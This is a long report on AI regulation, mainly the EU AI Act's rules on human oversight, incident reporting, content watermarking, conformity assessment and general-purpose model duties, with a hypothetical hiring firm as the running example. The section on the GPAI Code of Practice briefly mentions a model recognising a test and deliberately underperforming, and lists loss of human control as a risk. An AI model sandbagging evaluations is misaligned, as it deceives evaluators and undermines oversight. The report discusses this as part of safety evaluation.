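Reversing a decision is the hardest of these to make effective, because it comes too late once someone else has the job. Waiting a few days before sending rejections would help applicants more than a better button for reversing them.

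For staff, the draft covers training material, overload, conflicting tasks and regular review of who has which oversight duty. It also addresses measures that a provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on the residual risk and the review of borderline cases.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, gives guidance on human oversight. The German comment period closed on 16 February 2026. Because it is guidance, a firm could use the draft to plan training, but conformity would probably be hard to check.

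### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

In the firm's trial, recruiters reinstated 80 of the 120 qualified people the software had rejected. Experiments suggest that this share may be lower in everyday use.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

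If the client's recruiters caught errors as often as the very experienced radiologists, they would rescue 55 of the 120 people, and the wrong rejection rate would be 3.3%, above the firm's 3% limit. If they caught errors only as often as the inexperienced radiologists, they would rescue 24, and the rate would be 4.8%. Reading CVs is a different task, so these figures are only a warning, but they show how much the firm's compliance depends on a number it measured once.

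In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no group, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. No real job was at stake, which may have made participants less careful than they would be at work.

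In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs with AI assistance of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. This complicates human oversight under Article 14, because a provider that improves its model may weaken the human check on the errors that remain.

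The Joint Research Centre reported a similar problem in 2025 after an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair.

Some evidence also favours human review. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed both. The firm should therefore send recruiters the cases where they have information the model lacks, such as how a particular foreign qualification compares with a local one. A borderline score alone does not reliably identify these cases.

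Reminding recruiters about automation bias is unlikely to be enough. The European draft has a subclause on testing for it, but covers automation bias in less than a page. The firm could run such a test by placing 100 fictitious CVs of clearly qualified people in the review queue, each with a recommendation to reject. To stay within the 3% limit, recruiters have to overturn at least half of the software's wrongful rejections. If they caught 67 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share they catch would be about 58% to 76%, which is above half. If they caught 40, the firm could no longer count human review as an adequate control.

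The test should take place during ordinary work, because people read more carefully when they know they are being tested. It should also measure how often recruiters reject good candidates whom the software had passed, since oversight can add errors as well as remove them.

### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The hiring firm needs a contract that requires clients to send it figures regularly, since most of the evidence is in their logs.

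If recruiters used to overrule 13% of the borderline rejections and now overrule 3%, the software may have improved, or the recruiters may have stopped reading the applications. The fictitious CVs would help the firm tell which has happened, and a rise in quick confirmations in the logs would be an early sign that recruiters had stopped reading.

When monitoring uncovers a serious incident, Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting it to the authority in the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest date depends on the harm:

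| Type of incident | Latest report after the provider learns of it |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate the incident. It may not change the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes without first telling the authority. For the hiring firm, that means saving the old model before repairing it. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties.

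The deadlines work well for an accident, which has an obvious date, but are much harder to apply to discrimination. After finding a selection ratio of 0.71, the firm may need weeks of analysis before it knows whether it has broken the law. A careless firm could delay the report by delaying the analysis. The monitoring plan could make this harder by stating in advance which ratio triggers an investigation and how long that investigation may take.

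### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a substantial modification (an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose), even if only existing clients will use the new version. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment.

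The exemption is more useful when the plan is precise. The hiring firm could state that it will retrain the model every January on the same kinds of data, and that the new version must pass between 93% and 96% of qualified applicants. A version that passes 94% stays within the plan, but if a version passes only 90%, the firm should either withhold it or treat its release as a possible substantial modification.

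A plan to "improve the model as needed" would cover almost anything, so an authority should give it little weight. Changes by suppliers, such as an overnight update to the CV reader's language model, are easier to miss. prEN 18229-1 has a subclause on events that indicate a potential substantial modification, and the version numbers in the sample entry would help the firm notice such a change.

Under Article 25, a client that deploys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A client that retrains the software on its own staff records should get legal advice before anyone uses the retrained version.

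### Marking AI-generated content in the EU

Article 50 applies to many systems that are not high-risk, and its duties already apply. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that machines can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to Lewis Silkin, providers had to mark output from the start for systems released since 2 August 2026, and had until 2 December for older ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

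The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. In place of a harmonised standard, independent experts wrote a voluntary code, published in June 2026. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, conclude that no single technique meets all four criteria for most content. Signatories therefore add two layers:

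- digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to the file and recording that AI generated or altered the content
- an imperceptible watermark, which is a pattern within the content itself

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, believes that only C2PA, an open standard for recording a file's origin, meets the code's criteria for metadata. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text doesn't need one. A two-sentence rejection email drafted by the hiring software would probably be exempt, but text of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs a watermark.

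Signatories also provide a detection tool, normally free of charge. They test it on altered content, such as cropped images, recompressed video and paraphrased text, and report error rates. The code sets no maximum error rate, and signatories use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A provider could therefore both choose the test and judge the result, as in much of the work on accuracy and robustness.

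For text, signatories may restrict the detector to expert users because its results can be misleading. For example, suppose AI wrote 500 of 10,000 student essays, and a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 400 AI-written essays and 95 human-written ones, so almost one in five flags would be wrong.

### China's prescribed marks

China's mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 specifies the form of labels on AI-generated content. It took effect on 1 September 2025, together with labelling rules from the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies. A visible label must contain a term for AI and a word meaning "generated" or "synthetic". On an image, the text must be at least 5% as high as the shortest side, or 54 pixels on a 1,080 × 1,920 image. A video must show the label at the start for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm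 of short and long tones that spells "AI" in Morse code.

The standard also prescribes metadata fields, including a code for the service that produced the content and a number for the content. Platforms must look for this metadata when users upload files. They label the content as AI-generated if they find the metadata, and as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so. If neither applies but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI-generated content.

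| | EU: Article 50 and the code | China: labelling rules and GB 45438-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Signed metadata and a watermark, or an equally good alternative | Prescribed metadata; watermarks encouraged |
| Who adds visible labels | The deployer, for deepfakes and some published text | The generating service, for content that could mislead the public; platforms also add notices |
| Size of the label | Clear and distinguishable, with no fixed size | At least 5% of an image's shortest side |
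| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve metadata | Must check for metadata and label content |
| Exceptions | Text under human editorial responsibility; lighter disclosure for artistic works | Users may request output without a visible label, and the service keeps records for at least six months |

An inspector can check a Chinese label with a ruler and the metadata with a short program. European inspectors have no agreed test for whether a watermark is robust enough, so they have to use their judgment. The European approach leaves room for better techniques, and its second layer of marking can survive if someone removes the first. But China's duty on platforms fills a serious gap, because marks inform people only if someone reads them.

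### How well the marks survive

Metadata can disappear without any attack, since many services discard it when they process an upload. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms, and only one told viewers that the video was not real.

Watermarks last longer but are not secure either. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner presented UnMarker, an attack that alters an image's frequency patterns without access to the watermark detector. It reduced detection of the most resilient watermarks they tested to no more than 43%. Marks can help honest users identify most ordinary AI content, but a missing mark is poor evidence that a picture is real. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* adds that it may be difficult to decide who is liable when someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it.

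There is little evidence on compliance. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators before the European duty applied and found that only a minority had adequate watermarking. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, of which 103 had signed the part on marking, according to the European Commission (2026). They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Midjourney and xAI, which both offer image generators, are not on the list, although a provider can comply without signing.

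In China, large platforms such as WeChat and Douyin added labelling functions when the rules took effect, but that does not show how much content goes unlabelled. The European transition period for older systems ended only on 2 December 2026, so repeating the study of 50 image generators would now be a fair test of the law.

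## Assessing and certifying conformity

Before the hiring firm sells its software under the high-risk rules, it must complete a conformity assessment to determine whether its tests, risk analysis, logs and instructions satisfy the AI Act. For hiring software, the firm does this assessment itself.

### The technical documentation

Every assessment relies on the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires the provider to complete before release and keep up to date. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, Annex IV divides the minimum contents into nine parts:

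| Part of Annex IV | What the hiring firm could include |
|---|---|
| General description | Purpose, version number and the screen that recruiters see |
| Development | Past applications and their labels, the supplier's language model, test reports |
| Functioning and control | Error rates overall and for groups A and B |
| Suitability of the metrics | Why it relies on recall rather than F1 |
| Risk management | The 3% limit and the reasons for it |
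| Changes | What it altered in each version |
| Standards | EN 18286, and its own methods where no cited standard exists |
| Declaration of conformity | A copy |
| Monitoring after release | The plan for collecting figures from clients |

The documentation must contain all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. If the firm tried twenty samples and filed only the one that passed, the documentation would be incomplete. The firm also has to explain the trade-offs it made in meeting the requirements. An inspector should therefore be able to see why it chose a version that wrongly rejects 120 qualified applicants over one that wrongly rejects 300 but passes fewer unqualified ones.

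The amendment published by the Future of Life Institute requires notified bodies to accept the simplified form that the Commission must provide for smaller firms.

Authorities can demand the documentation, but the public cannot. The firm must also register its software in an EU database and upload the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. A rejected applicant could use the database to look up the accuracy the firm promises its clients, but not the tests that support it.

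### Which systems need an outside assessor

Under Article 43, either the provider carries out the assessment, which the Act calls internal control, or a notified body does. A notified body is an independent assessor that a state has designated for this work.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
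| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied cited standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| Medical devices, lifts and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the law on that product requires, using the AI Act's requirements as well |
| Vehicles and other products in Section B of Annex I | Whoever future rules for those products require |

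Biometrics here includes recognising faces in a crowd and inferring emotions from faces. For systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

The missing standards matter most for biometrics. Providers of biometric systems can use internal control only if they apply standards for Articles 9 to 15 that the Commission has cited, and it has not cited any yet. If the duties applied today, all of these providers would have to use a notified body. If the Commission later cites a standard with a restriction, they will need a notified body only for the restricted part.

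This rule is sensible because an authority can later check a provider's work against a method that experts have agreed on, but without such a method, someone independent should judge the provider's own. Lawmakers did not apply the same reasoning to hiring, where the firm may invent its own test for bias and decide by itself that the test is adequate.

Lawmakers explained in the Act's recitals that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers' experience was in product safety and the risks here are different. The Commission can extend it to hiring and the other uses after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

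Fitting AI into older procedures for regulated products has been difficult. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped those procedures for toys, lifts, medical devices and other products, and found that some cover the product but not its maker's quality management system. They consider this inadequate for AI, because a system can change or behave unpredictably after a single inspection. The Commission's proposed amendment would have added the quality management system but dropped the Act's own provisions on testing the AI, whereas the final text includes both.

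A product with AI counts as high-risk only if the law on that product requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues point out that most custom-made medical devices are exempt from such assessment, including software whose errors could lead to a patient's death. The high-risk requirements therefore do not apply to the AI in these devices, and the July 2026 amendment did not close this gap.

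### The hiring firm's route to the CE mark

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the firm verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the software meets the essential requirements. It also checks that its development process and monitoring after release match the documentation.

Suppose the documentation states that a recruiter must open every borderline application before the software can reject it. During the last check, an employee discovers that clients can turn this review off. The trial's 2% error rate no longer applies to the product, so the firm has to remove that option or assess the risk again.

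A careful firm would find this fault, but Annex VI requires neither new tests nor an assessor who took no part in development.

Next, a named person signs the EU declaration of conformity. In it, the firm identifies the software, states that the software complies with the Act and accepts sole responsibility for that statement. The firm also lists the harmonised standards it used and, because the software processes personal data, declares that the software complies with EU data protection law.

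The firm then adds the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, and registers the software. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. A client who sees no number after the mark can infer that the provider assessed its own software.

Authorities can still act against an AI system that carries a CE mark. An authority that finds a breach can give the firm at most 15 working days to correct it or withdraw the software. It can act over a missing declaration or registration without proving harm, and it can demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights. Jacobs and colleagues add that the mark does not protect a provider against product liability claims.

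### What a notified body does

A notified body examines the same two things, the quality management system and the technical documentation, but has much stronger powers to check them. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can demand further evidence, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It may examine the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

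A certificate lasts up to four years for the uses in Annex III and up to five for products. During that time the notified body carries out periodic audits, may test the system again and decides whether planned changes need a new assessment. Jacobs and colleagues note that internal control has no equivalent surveillance.

The hiring firm cannot choose this route, because Article 43 requires internal control for its software. It could pay an outside auditor to reassure clients, but the declaration would still be based on the firm's own assessment.

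It is uncertain how many notified bodies will be ready in time. Providers can check NANDO, the Commission's public database, for designated bodies that cover their type of system. The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, but Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states fell behind in appointing the authorities responsible. According to a document on IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments share papers, the Commission still planned to write guidelines on designation. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, only six months before the duties for those products begin.

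### Certificates, test reports and assurance cases

A client may receive several impressive documents about the same software, each supporting a different conclusion.

| | What someone examines | Result | Relevant standard | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management system certification | The firm's policies, roles and records | A certificate for the organisation | ISO/IEC 17021-1 for the certifier | Whether this version works |
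| Product certification | A defined product, against set requirements | A certificate for the product | ISO/IEC 17065 for the certifier | Whether later versions still comply |
| Laboratory testing | Samples, by a stated method | A report with measurements | ISO/IEC 17025 for the laboratory | Whether the result is good enough |
| Assurance case | The reasoning that connects evidence to a claim | A structured argument | ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 for the argument | Whether its writers left anything out |

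An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organization's AI management system. A laboratory could test software that screens applicants and find that it wrongly rejects 6% of qualified ones, without judging whether that rate is acceptable.

An assurance case starts from a claim, such as "with human review, the software wrongly rejects at most 3% of this client's qualified applicants". The firm then breaks it down into smaller claims that together would make it true:

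- the software alone wrongly rejects 6% of qualified applicants
- recruiters rescue at least half of those people
- the applicants in the tests resemble the client's applicants
- the label "qualified" is right

The firm supports the first claim with test results and the second with the trial in which recruiters rescued 80 of 120 people. A reviewer then looks for the weakest point, which here is probably the label, since nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. A test report could leave that assumption unstated, but a good assurance case lists it separately and shows how little evidence supports it.

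People can write an assurance case to defend a conclusion they have already reached, so it needs a reviewer who is free to reject it. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

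### Who checks the assessors

Each EU country has a national accreditation body, a public authority that checks whether certifiers and laboratories are competent and impartial. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German one, describe accreditation as the preferred way for a notified body to prove its competence. A separate notifying authority designates the notified body. If doubts arise later, the Commission can investigate and, if the member state fails to act, withdraw the designation.

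Countries may combine some of these roles. In Cyprus, one commissioner designates notified bodies and supervises the market, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). This is simple to run, but an office that approved an assessor may be slow to admit that a product the assessor passed is unsafe.

Accreditation is also specific to a type of work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. Meeting it qualifies a body to audit the hiring firm, but not to certify the firm's software. For notified bodies under the AI Act, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, because notified bodies assess technical documentation as well as management. A client should therefore ask what kind of work a certifier's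 accreditation covers.

Competent assessors can still reach different results if they use different procedures. Three unfinished documents are meant to help:

- prEN 18285, a European draft, links assessment activities to the phases of a system's life. StandICT.eu describes its main audience as the people who design and run certification schemes.
- ISO/IEC 42107 will give guidance on developing such schemes. According to ETUC, a committee draft had won approval, with comments, by February 2026.
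- ISO/IEC 26582 would cover how to assess whether an AI system gives correct results. In February 2026 national bodies were still voting on whether to start it.

The hiring firm's clients would gain most from ISO/IEC 26582, because it concerns the software's results, but it was the least advanced of the three.

### A self-certified emotion recognition system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) carried out a self-assessment of a real system, the software behind RIOT. RIOT is an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression, captured by a webcam. The software classifies expressions as anger, fear, calm or surprise.

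They used the AI assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire about six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed only reliability and fairness because they did not have time for other dimensions that also carried medium risk.

They rebuilt the original software because nobody maintained it any more. The rebuilt model classified 54% of the validation images correctly. Testing then showed that the model had little confidence in its answers, a problem the accuracy figure had hidden. Its average confidence was 27%, barely above the 25% that an equal split among the four emotions would give. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread that confidence, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four options of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4).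 The data also had no labels for sex, race or age, so nobody could compare results across groups.

Autischer and colleagues added a third set of images, used another program to estimate the missing labels, and trained a larger network.

| | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
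| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not reported | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Largest gap between racial groups | Not reported | 7.9 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not reported | 45.6% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | Not reported | 54.9% |

The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the improvement is approximate. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the new model met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions.

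That verdict is generous. They required an accuracy of at least 60% without explaining why that is enough. They called the gaps between groups acceptable, although accuracy was more than 22 points lower for people aged 70 and over than for younger people. They left this gap because they found no more training data and older people are not the installation's main audience, but they acknowledged that other uses would require a solution.

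Ideally, a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. The first model's accuracy was twice its confidence. The improved model was right 68.2% of the time with an average confidence of 78.7%, so if both figures come from the same images, it is overconfident by about ten percentage points. Autischer and colleagues counted the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, but an outside assessor might have asked them to compare confidence with accuracy.

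The assessment had no legal force. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and Fraunhofer completed it before the Act was final. Answering its questions is not one of the procedures in Article 43, which also require a quality management system and evidence on every essential requirement. Under the high-risk rules, RIOT's provider would need a notified body even if it had completed an internal control, because emotion recognition belongs to biometrics and no cited standard covers the essential requirements.

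The exercise was still worthwhile because it led to a better model and revealed the low confidence, which the same researchers had missed in an earlier assessment based on documents. A provider could use the catalogue in the same way during development, when faults are easiest to correct.

### Would outside assessors do better?

In the emotion recognition study, the people who built the system also decided which gaps were acceptable. They published their figures and had nothing to sell. A firm with a launch date has more reason to be lenient and can keep its tests confidential.

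The best arguments for self-assessment are speed and capacity. A provider knows its system better than any outside assessor, and a shortage of assessors can keep useful products off the market. In 2023, for example, the EU postponed deadlines for many older medical devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because notified bodies could not assess them all in time.

Cost is a weaker argument. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, or 2% to 4% of the price. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, but a provider needs that system on either route. These estimates predate the final law, and a notified body that had to run its own test on 1,000 qualified applicants would probably charge far more.

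Outside assessment does not guarantee safety either, as the Poly Implant Prothèse breast implants showed. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2016, *The BMJ*) compared 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices. Private notified bodies assess such devices in the EU, while a public agency assesses them in the United States. Of the devices approved first in the EU, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. The US agency also required more clinical evidence, so the difference may be due to the requirements as much as to who assessed the devices. The study did not cover self-assessed products.

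In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the assessor's incentives more directly, in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and normally each plant chose and paid its own. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

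Under the AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body can normally choose which one to use and pays it, much like the ordinary plants in Gujarat. The 2026 amendment creates a partial exception for systems under the AI Office, such as those built on the same company's general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission has a notified body do the work on its behalf, but the provider still pays that body directly.

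Requiring every provider of hiring software to use a notified body of its own choice could create long queues without making assessments much more independent. Authorities could instead select some self-assessed systems at random, choose the assessors, and have them test each system on data its provider has never seen. This would require fewer assessors and give the Commission evidence of how well internal control works, which it must consider before extending outside assessment to hiring software.

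## Rules for general-purpose models and AI agents

The hiring firm could set a 3% limit on wrong rejections because it knew what its software was for. The company that supplies the firm's language model doesn't know how each customer will use it. The same model may read CVs for the firm, translate contracts for another customer and write code for a third.

### Models without an intended purpose

Most of the methods described so far depend on an intended purpose. Test data must represent the people a system will affect, accuracy means success at the system's task, and a risk analysis begins with the uses the provider specifies. The supplier of a general-purpose model cannot say who those people are or what the task is.

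Publishing one error rate would not solve this. Suppose the model misreads 1% of the skills listed in CVs. If each CV lists ten skills and the errors are independent, the model will misread at least one skill in about 10% of CVs (1 − 0.99¹⁰). That may not matter to a website that suggests job adverts, but an applicant to the hiring firm could lose an interview because of it.

The Act's risk levels apply to specific uses of AI, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains. Lawmakers therefore wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and form part of many systems. That chapter's duties fall on the company that provides the model. The hiring firm remains responsible for the software it builds with the model.

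Responsibility is harder to assign when a company sells a platform on which clients build their own AI tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes two options for such a company. The company can exclude uses such as hiring, both in the contract and by technical means, or it can design the platform for the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger. If the platform makes CV screening easy to set up, an exclusion in the terms of service alone would probably not protect the company. Excluding uses turns away customers, while designing for the strictest rules makes clients pay for high-risk compliance even if they only want a tool for meeting notes.

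### What the AI Act requires of model providers

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They have to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content they used for training

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses a systemic risk.

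The second duty helps the hiring firm most, because the firm can learn from the supplier, for example, whether the model reads some languages less reliably than others. But the firm cannot limit its own risk analysis to what the supplier discloses, since Article 9 covers every foreseeable risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU's market or society. These providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and evaluate their models, including by attacking them.

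The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. A common estimate of that number is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is above it. Developers can calculate this before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods get more capability from the same number of operations. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and may take their autonomy and access to tools into account.

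Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a model provider itself if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the hiring firm trained the smaller of these two models further on 50,000 applications of 2,000 tokens each. That would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a third of the original training compute is 50,000 times that. The firm would therefore not become a provider of the model, though it would still be the provider of the hiring software.

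### A code in place of standards

CEN and CENELEC are writing their AI Act standards for high-risk systems, so these standards will not cover how a model provider can meet Article 55. Until standards for models exist, providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission, its transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53, and its safety and security chapter covers Article 55. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes this as two tiers, with baseline requirements for every provider and stricter ones for the few models with systemic risk.

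Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They warn that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Code gives no presumption of conformity, although a table in *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists it as giving one. A provider that does not sign the Code must show its compliance in another way.

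### From a list of risks to a release decision

A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks and the criteria it will use to decide whether to release a model. At least once a year after release, the company checks whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

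The company then identifies the risks of each model. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers

It also has to look for other risks, and the Code's examples include risks to privacy and non-discrimination. The supplier of the hiring firm's model should therefore consider what happens if a thousand employers use the model. If it undervalues foreign degrees, all of them could reject the same person, whereas a human recruiter with the same fault affects only one employer's applicants.

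A low score on an evaluation can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means getting the model's best possible performance, for instance by improving its instructions and tools. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which Samwald and colleagues class as deception.

After release, the company normally has to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not punish them for publishing what they find, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

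To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached. Suppose a developer tests its model on 100 difficult hacking tasks and promises stronger safeguards if it solves more than 50. The model solves 38. By the simple formula from the hiring trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 48%, so the model seems to be below the tier. But if users later give it better tools that raise its score by 15 points, it will reach 53 and pass the tier. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for such gains and for safeguards that fail.

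The developer chooses the tasks, the tier and the margin and has to justify them, but the Code doesn't fix how much risk is acceptable. The draft risk management standard likewise leaves the hiring firm to choose its 3%. A lenient choice by the model developer could have far worse consequences, and most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers.

If the risk is not acceptable, the company cannot go ahead until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. Some safeguards change what the model does or who can use it, such as filters, training to refuse certain requests and gradual release. Others protect the model against theft, because a thief could remove the filters. The attackers to plan for under the Code include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

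Before release, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. The report contains the company's reasons for accepting the risks, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and all relevant test results. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the company cannot show only its best examples. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months. The company publishes only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

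The deadlines for reporting serious incidents resemble those for high-risk systems, with an additional limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Someone in the company also has to be responsible for each part of this work. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the Code's eighth commitment, which covers this. It focuses on the measure that defines four responsibilities, which most needs clarification, and provides a checklist for it. The table shows an allocation that is sufficient for a large company under the Code.

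| Responsibility | Task | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | The executives in charge of research and products |
| Support and monitoring | Help and check the risk owners, and assess risks | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
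| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

As in the hiring firm's management system, the person who assesses the risks is therefore not the one who wants to release the product. But the chief risk officer works for the same company and may also gain from an early release, so this separation is a weaker check than outside review.

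The company also has to give these people staff, money, information and computing power. A risk team without computing power cannot repeat an evaluation and has to trust the developers' results.

### Three American state laws

In the United States, three states require the largest developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks. This is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

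| Law | What the developer must do | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026; incident reports within 15 days | The state's attorney general, who can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | Register, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | From 1 January 2027; incident reports within 72 hours | A state office in the Department of Financial Services |
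| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | An independent auditor |

The hiring firm is far too small to be covered by these laws. New York's duties, for example, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws also wouldn't do much for rejected applicants, since SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

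All three laws largely leave the content of the framework to the developer. California's law lists subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside evaluators, but sets no threshold itself. A developer could therefore comply by following a framework that commits it to very little.

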